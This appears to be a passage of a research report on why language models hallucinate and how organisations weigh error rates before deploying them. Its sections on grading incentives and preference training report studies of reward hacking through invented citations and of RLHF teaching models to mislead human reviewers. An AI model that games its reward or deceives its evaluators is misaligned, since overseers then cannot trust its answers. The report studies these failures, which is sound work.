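err ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

The classifier can make two kinds of error, and both imply that the model produces false output. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which explains the factor of 2. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model must still produce low-probability texts about as often as they really occur, and very few of the ones it can produce are valid.

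Suppose a model has never seen a certain woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date. This is correct for every date except her actual birthday, so the classifier gets all the errors right and the only valid item wrong, and c is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

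If the model always replies "I don't know", it makes no errors. The bound permits this because δ is then 1. All of the model's output is above the threshold, but none of the training text is, since that text always gives a date.

#### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Predicting an overall error rate also requires knowing how many facts are missing from the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. For facts, Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

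Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A base model that imitates the text will write about such people's birthdays equally often, and it will almost always get the date wrong. The model may still state correctly the birthdays mentioned only once, which serve here only to estimate how many others are missing.

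With singleton rate *s*, *N* training examples and at least *K* possible wrong answers to each question, the full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, K is 364. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 7.7% with a million training examples and at least 18.0% with 100 million. With a thousand examples, the correction for sample size is larger than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so nobody can raise the bound by much. Base models seldom get country capitals wrong. Capitals appear in training text again and again, so s is close to zero and the theorem again gives no useful bound.

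#### What the bound assumes

The singleton theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, written in only one way, that the training examples resemble the questions users will ask, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these last conditions fail, so the simplifying assumptions mostly make their result conservative.

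Calibration is the most important assumption. Pretraining tends to produce it, because training has not finished if scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions. Later training can reduce it. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. The bound therefore applies to base models and doesn't give a minimum error rate for the chatbots that people use.

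It also leaves out some of the best-known hallucinations. Authors, journals and libraries mention a publication many times, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. It classes this as a problem of poor models, along with mistakes in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. It receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer. That comparison makes the explanation convincing for letter counting. There is no such comparison for invented references,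 so attributing them to a poor model does little to explain them.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli tried to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination, which they define as any difference between a model's output and the output of a correct function. They list all possible models, pair each with a question, and construct a "truth" in which the correct answer to each question differs from the paired model's answer. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. This shows that no program can be right about everything, but it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary questions. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it differs from the correct output.

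Kalai and colleagues also discuss later proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text.

The paper counters the claim that hallucinations are inevitable with a simple example. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the stored questions, do sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

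The counterexample refutes the literal claim, but a chatbot that could answer only a fixed list of questions would have little practical value. None of these proofs establishes how many correct answers a useful model would have to give up to avoid hallucinating, which is the practical issue. *Innovation* (2026) takes a more promising direction. It identifies the weakest condition that implies hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework. Researchers can estimate that condition directly from a model, whereas they have to estimate the missing facts and the miscalibration through proxies.

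### Fine-tuning on answers the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make up facts. Suppose a contractor writes an example answer that names the director of an obscure film. If the model already knows the director, it learns to report what it knows, but otherwise it learns to give a plausible name. An example that says "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold what it knows if it does know the answer. The contractor can't see which facts the model has learned, so even accurate examples can teach the wrong habit.

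In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues checked which facts one of Google's PaLM 2 models could already recall, then fine-tuned it on sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, which fits Kalai and colleagues' description of hallucination falling at first and rising later.

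In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues found the same problem in long answers. When they fine-tuned a model on answers written using retrieved documents, its answers became less factual, even though the training answers were more factual than its own. For requests that depended on facts, training on examples the model had written itself worked better, since these were less likely to contain information new to it.

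Together these experiments are good evidence that Schulman's mechanism exists, but they don't show that it is the largest cause of error in any commercial model. In OpenAI's 2022 chart, the model trained only to imitate contractors hallucinated less than InstructGPT did, so imitation isn't always the more harmful training step.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

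Benchmarks that score only accuracy can affect a model even if nobody trains it on them, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and versions. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every SimpleQA question and gets over three quarters wrong, but its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declines often and makes far fewer errors. A team that looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini.

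Preference training could reward invention in a similar way if the people or models that rank answers don't check them, because a made-up reference then looks as good as a real one. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a substitute for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models behave as this explanation predicts. He put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models from different stages of training in three families.

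The invented-citation rate was 4.8% before post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) and 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in their base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. He also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which were real. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time because that output contained more citations.

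A third of the questions had obscure but real sources, and another third had no correct source. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase invented references most on the questions that made invention most likely, but it didn't. He also accepts that instruction-following could explain the other results, since a post-trained model asked for sources will try to supply some. The judge, which he checked against one person's labels, sometimes failed to find real works, so some of the measured rates of invention are probably too high. Despite these doubts, asking a post-trained model of this kind for references when it has no search tool is likely to produce more fake ones.

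### What reasoning fixes and what it doesn't

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its newer reasoning models hallucinated more than an older one on PersonQA, an internal set of questions on public facts about people.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims than o1, and so more correct claims and more false ones, and said it needed more research to find out why. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% without a clear answer and o3 only 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 therefore gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This is consistent with o3 having somewhat more knowledge and guessing much more. o4-mini, a smaller model, had less knowledge than o1 and guessed more.

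In later results, reasoning seems to help with some kinds of error and not others. More reasoning effort greatly reduced GPT-6.1 Terra's errors on OpenAI's test but made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5 on the legal questions in HalluHard. These results don't show that reasoning generally makes hallucination worse.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separated two of these kinds. They took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted both, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the model has to say whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity was Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. They also asked about that fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the models knew it. The models had no search tool.

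| | Errors, less thinking | Errors, more thinking | Share of errors where the model knew both facts (less / more thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% / 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% / 80% |

With less thinking, more than half of each model's errors occurred on questions where it could state both relevant facts when asked directly. A model can answer a direct question correctly by luck, so the true shares are probably a little lower. Gemini helped write the questions, so its lead over the other models is hard to interpret.

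Extra thinking mainly helped Claude use facts it had already learned. When it had learned both facts, its error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.6%. When it was missing at least one, the rate fell only from 39.7% to 28.9%. This is to be expected, since thinking can't supply a birthday that was missing from the model's training data. GPT-5.2 barely improved in the first case and got slightly worse in the second, so developers can't assume that a higher effort setting will help.

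Hu and colleagues think models leave these facts unused because stronger associations from pretraining override them. In their example, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions of this sort, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

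The explanation is less well supported than the results. Their theorem assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change which one the model favours, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also checked whether models preferred the more famous scientist and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 with more thinking was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was the more famous one and 13.5% otherwise. They now suspect that more specific links, such as between a person and an award, explain the errors, but they couldn't inspect the training data to count them.

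### How a model recognises that it doesn't know

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic interpretability study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, offers some evidence about what happens inside a model before it declines to answer. The study broke the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable idea. When a user asked a question, features that lead the model to decline were active by default, but familiar names activated other features that suppressed them. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

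The same mechanism can go wrong without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he hadn't written. It had recognised his name, and this apparently suppressed its default refusal even though it lacked the fact it needed. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma models. By adjusting these features, they could make a model refuse to answer or invent an answer.

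This would explain why the models in HalluHard's side experiment declined to discuss invented papers but gave wrong answers about obscure real ones. However, the evidence covers only a few models, all older than the current ones, and Anthropic's method captures only some of what the model computes.

Familiarity also can't reveal an error when the model knows the facts but fails to use them. Hu and colleagues tested several error detectors on a small Llama model's answers to their scientist questions. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Three detectors that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and semantic entropy, the measure from Farquhar and colleagues, scored 0.53. A detector given both scientists' full profiles, which were enough to settle the question, scored 0.99.

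### One question through a retrieval system

Retrieval gives the model such documents before it answers. Suppose an American company gives new parents 16 weeks of leave after six months of employment. Its outdated 2023 handbook gives them 10 weeks after a year. An employee who joined eight months ago asks the company's assistant, "How much parental leave do I get, and how much of my salary will I receive?" The assistant can make a mistake at several points.

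**The document is missing.** An assistant is asked about a policy, but nobody has uploaded the current handbook, and the search returns pages about public holidays. The assistant should reply that it can't find the policy. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing even when a model can search, because declining to answer after a failed search still scores no points.

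**The search fetches the wrong passage.** It returns the 2023 handbook, and the assistant tells the employee that she doesn't qualify yet, an answer that is grounded in the retrieved text but wrong. Finding several passages that agree may not help because, as Huang notes, they can all be copies of one article. Systems that search in steps can also carry an early mistake into later searches. If leave depends on which subsidiary employs her and the assistant identifies the wrong one, every later search can return consistent pages about the wrong company.

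Labelling each passage with its source might let the model detect the old date. Huang reviews an experiment that compared the same system with and without labels. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. The overall gain was 0.6 points.

**The model answers from memory despite the retrieved text.** The search returns the current handbook, which sets different leave terms, but the assistant replies "12 weeks". That is the leave US federal law gives eligible employees after a year in the job, and a great many web pages repeat it. It is hard to give a single rate for this error because it depends on how the passage conflicts with the model's memory. When researchers wrote a coherent false account, models accepted it very readily. Other experiments may have found lower acceptance partly because they only swapped one name in a passage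 for another, which is less persuasive.

Developers can make the model rely more on the passage by using context-aware decoding, which compares the probability of each next token with and without the passage and favours tokens that the passage made more likely. Here the method would favour "16", but if the search had returned the old handbook, the method would favour "ten" just as strongly. It makes answers more faithful to whatever the search finds, so it increases errors when the search finds wrong information.

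The model can also overlook a passage even when the passage doesn't conflict with what it learned in training. How well models answer depends on where the passage appears in a long prompt, so adding more documents can make the right one harder to use.

**The model fills a gap between passages.** One page of the handbook gives 16 weeks of leave but doesn't mention pay. Another page states that employees on *medical* leave receive 80% of their salary. The assistant writes, "You get 16 weeks at 80% of your salary," and cites both pages. Both pages are real and each contains one of the numbers, but neither supports the claim that the 16-week leave is paid at 80%. In HalluHard, when models answered research questions with web search, most of their failed claims also cited a real source.

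A developer can find out which of these happened by making a few changes to the prompt. Huang describes supplying a verified passage directly, replacing it with a plausible false one, and moving it within an otherwise identical prompt. If the assistant answers correctly when given the right handbook, the error came from the search. If it still answers "12 weeks", better search won't fix the error.

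Hu and colleagues did something similar by adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt. Six of the eight model settings then made no errors, and the worst had a 3.4% error rate. This is strong evidence that models can use a short, relevant document when choosing between only two candidates. Writing a long answer from twenty documents of uneven quality is much harder, as the scores on FACTS Grounding suggest.

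### What search and abstention gain, and what they cost

Search is a better remedy than abstention when some page contains the answer, because search can correct a wrong answer, while abstention can only withhold it and always withholds some right answers too. Search brought models close to perfect on SimpleQA Verified and halved Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate on HalluHard.

Kalai and colleagues measured that trade-off on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave the first if they did or abstained if they didn't. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

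| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| with the check | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| with the check | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| with the check | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| with the check | 34% | 20% | 46% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per hundred questions, a trade most users would accept. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and ten right ones, so a user who could easily verify answers might reasonably turn it off. The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who reports accuracy has a reason not to use it, which is Kalai and colleagues' point about incentives. Between 9% and 20% of answers were still wrong, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the check.

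Telling a model how it will be graded takes fewer resources. When the prompt explained a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's net score (right minus wrong, per hundred questions) rose from 5 to 18, Grok 4's from 2 to 22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question, even though they had been told the scoring rule.

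The effect of weaker instructions depends heavily on the model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. These rates don't reflect how many questions about real species went unanswered. In Naboulsi's study, open-weight models almost never abstained when the prompt permitted it.

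### What is proved, what is measured and what is conjecture

The proofs show that, in idealised settings, a calibrated base model must make errors on arbitrary facts it hasn't seen, guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, and no program can answer every possible question correctly. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote. His co-authors say a later empirical study largely supports the predicted link between singletons, calibration and hallucination, but that link concerns pretraining. None of the theorems rules out a finished model that is reliably grounded on a defined task, especially if it may decline to answer.

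The measurements mostly cover particular models and question sets. The best-supported findings are that fine-tuning a model on new facts can damage its existing knowledge, that models often fail to use facts they can state, and that supplying the right document removes most errors on simple comparisons. The tradeoff between wrong answers and unanswered questions is also well measured for the four models above, though only on short questions.

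We can still only guess how much each cause contributes to a current chatbot's errors. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy-based grading rewards guessing, and they may be right that this is why hallucination persists, but they don't show how much guessing it has caused. Naboulsi writes that proving the role of reward would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The cleanest version would train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare their errors and how many questions they leave unanswered. Only a developer with a large training budget could do this at the scale of current models.

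## Deciding whether the remaining error rate permits deployment

An organisation can make good use of a model that is sometimes wrong, just as it employs people who are sometimes wrong, if the errors cost less than the work is worth. Wrong output has cost companies money, but many have deployed language models anyway, usually in ways that limit the damage an error can do.

### What companies report about inaccuracy

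McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the respondents, who work on AI governance, risk or investment, 74% called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk. Nearly two thirds said security and risk concerns kept them from fully scaling AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). These concerns may include wrong output, but they also cover hackers and leaked data. About 8% of the organisations reported an AI-related incident of any kind.

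IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade magazine's account of an earlier McKinsey survey, reports that 51% of respondents had seen at least one negative consequence of AI use, and 30% had seen one that came from inaccuracy. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports that 1,993 people in 105 countries answered the survey in June and July 2025.

A year later, the figure was higher in AlphaSense's *New Report* (2026), where 62% of 1,028 people who make decisions about AI in finance, consulting and other businesses said that at least one bad AI output had harmed them. Some had cited a wrong statistic (30%), quoted a fabricated source (21%) or made a wrong decision (20%). In insightsoftware's *Why Don't Data Leaders Trust AI?* (2026), 26% of organisations had suffered negative consequences from hallucinations or unreliable AI, which could include problems such as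 repeated crashes.

AlphaSense and insightsoftware sell software to people who worry about accuracy, and McKinsey sells advice. The "at least one" measure also counts an embarrassing slide the same as a lost client. The bigger problem is that none of these results measures how many organisations cancelled a project because of errors, which is what "blocks" would mean. Harm may even be a sign of heavy use. Mitchell (2025), in *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*, reports that the organisations getting the most from AI had more negative consequences than the others.

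### Legal research tools and invented cases

The best evidence of harm comes from law, where outsiders have tested commercial products and courts put the failures on record.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which run the leading legal databases, sell assistants that search those databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that claim with more than 200 legal questions, registering their plan in advance and reading the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Their hallucination rate is therefore the share of answers with either error, and it combines failures of truthfulness and groundedness.

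The assistants hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database but much worse than advertised. The products also failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Of the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard from a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

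These figures describe products from 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes them in the present tense and cites the 2025 journal version, which makes them look newer than they are. Later evidence suggests that the problem persists. On HalluHard's legal questions, strong general models with web search failed on about a third of claims in early 2026, which is not the same as failing on a third of answers.

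Newer legal products also appear in court cases involving AI errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It lists three US cases from two days in April 2026 in which lawyers had used LexisNexis products or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. An entry can name a tool without establishing that the tool produced the error.

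Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, put it at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the US entries, and lawyers were involved in 587. Many entries record only a warning. Among US cases that involve a lawyer and have a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000.

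The count can't show how often legal AI is wrong, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with it. If the number of such filings had quadrupled while the error rate halved, the count would still have doubled. The count also misses many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases. Still, the record shows that fabricated cases regularly get past lawyers, and that lawyers keep using the tools.

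In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the welfare system. A university researcher had noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed, so the hallucinations apparently did not affect the advice.

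### Companies are deploying the models anyway

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey from May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed flat at 22%. The 40% is a share of 595 respondents, not of large firms. Across all 1,719 respondents, no more than 12% reported agents at scale in any single function. Adoption is therefore uneven, but it is hard to reconcile with a general block on deployment.

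Costs and internal obstacles also limit companies' use of AI. One in five respondents to the same survey said operating costs had done so at their organisation. In a survey by PYMNTS (2026), a payments news site, only 11% of executives blamed their difficulties on the technology, while others cited poor internal data, budgets and approvals. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers commissioned by the software company SAS. Their most common reason for overriding an AI decision was a poor explanation of how the system had reached it, cited more than twice as often as a wrong output.

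Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that only 25% of more than 3,200 leaders said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. This does not show that model errors are what prevents deployment, because experiments fail for many reasons and the figure does not separate out those that failed on accuracy.

ChatSee (2026), which sells software for tracking AI failures, analysed more than 10,000 of them and classed fewer than 10% as hallucination. In the largest group, 31.1%, the system failed to resolve a problem or to pass it to a person, as when a bank's assistant replies politely to a report of suspicious activity but alerts nobody. The analysis is useful as a list of what else can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about proportions. ChatSee collected the failures from public reports, open datasets, system logs and its own research, and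 warns against reading them as market rates. A fluent false answer that nobody notices will not appear in an incident report. ChatSee also counts retrieval failures separately, and some of these would probably count as ungrounded answers under a stricter definition.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in pilot or full use and interviewed 20 teams. Reliability was the builders' biggest difficulty, and they dealt with it mainly by restricting what the agents could do. In 68% of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% served the company's own employees, where a mistake does less harm. One agent investigates software faults and writes a report for an engineer, but cannot change the software. All of these projects had already reached users, so the survey excludes any that were abandoned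 earlier because of errors.

Hallucination does not, then, block enterprise deployment in general. It limits how much work companies are willing to leave unchecked.

### Pricing an undetected error

To decide whether to deploy a model for a particular use, an organisation first needs to estimate the cost of an uncaught error. Suppose a retailer's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, 2% of them are wrong, and each wrong answer costs $50 in refunds, staff time and lost business. The 2,000 errors would cost the retailer $100,000 a month.

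The retailer could pay people to read every answer before it goes out. At $0.50 an answer, review costs $50,000. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 400 get through and cost $20,000. The total is $70,000, so review saves $30,000 a month.

If an error costs only $5, perhaps because the customer simply asks again, the loss without review is $10,000. Review still costs $50,000 and leaves $2,000 of loss, so the retailer would spend $52,000 to avoid a loss of $10,000. In general, review pays for itself when

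cost of reviewing an answer < error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error.

With these figures, full review saves money only if an error costs more than $31.25. It can also become a waste of money if the model improves. At an error rate of 1%, the loss without review is $50,000, and the total cost with review is $60,000.

Whether to use the assistant depends on what its answers are worth. If each answer saves $2 of staff time, 100,000 answers a month save $200,000, before subtracting the cost of errors and review.

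| Cost of an undetected error | Loss without review | Review plus remaining loss | Best net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10,000 | $52,000 | +$190,000, without review |
| $50 | $100,000 | $70,000 | +$130,000, with review |
| $5,000 | $10,000,000 | $2,050,000 | −$1,850,000, with review |

Without review, the highest tolerable error rate is the value of an answer divided by the cost of an error. For an answer worth $2, that rate is 4% if an error costs $50 and 0.04% if it costs $5,000. If an error costs $5, the rate is 40%, which is absurd because customers would abandon an assistant that was wrong that often. The cost of an error depends on the error rate, so an estimate made at 2% shouldn't be applied at 40%.

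A moderate average cost can also include a rare disaster. Fifty errors average $50 each if 49 of them cost $1 and one costs $2,451. If the expensive errors can be recognised in advance, for example because they all concern allergies, it is better to remove that subject from the assistant than to review everything. The estimate should also include the customer's losses, because otherwise the retailer will tolerate errors whose costs fall on other people.

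The decision also depends on how many errors the retailer's staff would make without the assistant. If they would get 1.5% of the answers wrong, the assistant adds only 500 errors a month, which cost $25,000.

### Cheap errors, reviewed work and blocked uses

The rows of the table correspond to three situations that companies already distinguish. Errors do little harm when the user can spot and discard a bad answer at once, as with suggested product names or a rough search through old meeting notes. Such uses can go ahead with current models and little formal checking. Suggested search terms also qualify because the results show whether they worked, but a plausible summary of a meeting the reader missed does not, because the reader has no similar way to check it.

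Much professional work belongs in the middle row. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, and find that even agents built for customers usually support an expert who makes the final check. Legal research is similar. An assistant that is wrong on a fifth of questions can still save time if the lawyer treats its answer as a list of cases to read, but it becomes dangerous if the lawyer copies the answer straight into a brief.

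A use is blocked when the expected harm from errors outweighs the benefit, even with the available review. Setting drug doses without a pharmacist is a likely example, though the same model might be acceptable for drafting a dosing note that a pharmacist checks. Because the decision depends on how the model is used, surveys can find both high adoption and widespread concern without contradiction.

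### How well people catch fluent errors

The saving from review depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors. In the $50 example, they have to catch half for review to break even. If they catch only 40%, the retailer pays $50,000 for review and still loses $60,000 to the errors they miss, which is $10,000 more than it would lose without review.

Experiments give reason to doubt that human reviewers catch a high share of errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. After it, people approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming tasks. The models were small by today's standards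 and the judges had little time, but reviewers paid $0.50 an answer also work under time pressure.

Expertise offers limited protection against a model's errors, because skilled people can follow a persuasive wrong answer even on a question they could have solved alone. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The study doesn't directly measure how often reviewers catch errors, since the consultants were doing the task themselves rather than reviewing someone else's answer.

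Court cases suggest that review of AI output is often only nominal. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. In AlphaSense's survey, 79% of respondents said they always or often had to verify AI output, yet 62% had suffered from bad output. Some of that harm may have occurred before they learned to check.

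Omissions are even harder to catch. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, by the head of a regulatory data company, describes an answer that identifies the right law but misses an amendment or an exception. Every statement in the answer is correct, so a reviewer who checks each one will pass it. His company sells the remedy, but the problem is real, and the refund answer that left out the rule on sale items has the same problem.

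An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding answers with known errors to their normal queue and removing them before they reach customers. If reviewers find 55 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 45% and 65%, so the organisation doesn't yet know whether review is worth paying for. The planted errors should be ones the assistant has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Reviewers are also less likely to skim if they are told to "open the cited page and find the sentence that gives the deadline" than if they are told to "check this answer".

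### A test on the organisation's own questions

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of model, but they rarely match a company's documents or customers. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their own contexts. Few companies have built a replacement. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator and found that only three had a structured test set with automated evaluation. A quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. The sample is tiny, but these companies build AI products, so ordinary businesses are unlikely to be much better prepared.

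The retailer should draw its test questions at random from real customer questions, add extra ones on subjects where mistakes are expensive, and report the two groups separately. Some questions should have no answer in the retailer's documents. The test has to run on the whole system customers will use, including the search step, the current documents and the instructions. People who know the policies should write down what a correct answer must contain, and the retailer should set its error limit before anyone sees the results.

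The size of the test needed depends on the decision. If 2% of 1,000 random answers are wrong, the true error rate could be between about 1.1% and 2.9%, which at $50 an error means a monthly loss between $57,000 and $143,000. Full review is worth its cost above an error rate of 1.25%, so this test almost settles whether to review every answer. At $5,000 an error, the limit was 0.04%, and the retailer would need about 7,500 answers without a single error to show that the assistant met it. Few organisations will pay for a test that large, so in practice many uses of this kind stay blocked for lack of proof that the model is good enough.

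Pan and colleagues found a cheaper approach in several industries. Teams start with a small set of questions and expert answers, collect real interactions once people use the system, and have experts add the difficult ones to the set. This works well for finding faults, but the added cases will make the error rate on the set higher than in ordinary use, so the team still needs a random sample to estimate losses.

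### Choosing controls

Different controls remove different errors, so the choice of controls should depend on which errors appear in testing. Restricting the assistant to a few approved documents helps if it has been answering from memory or from old web pages, but someone then has to keep those documents up to date.

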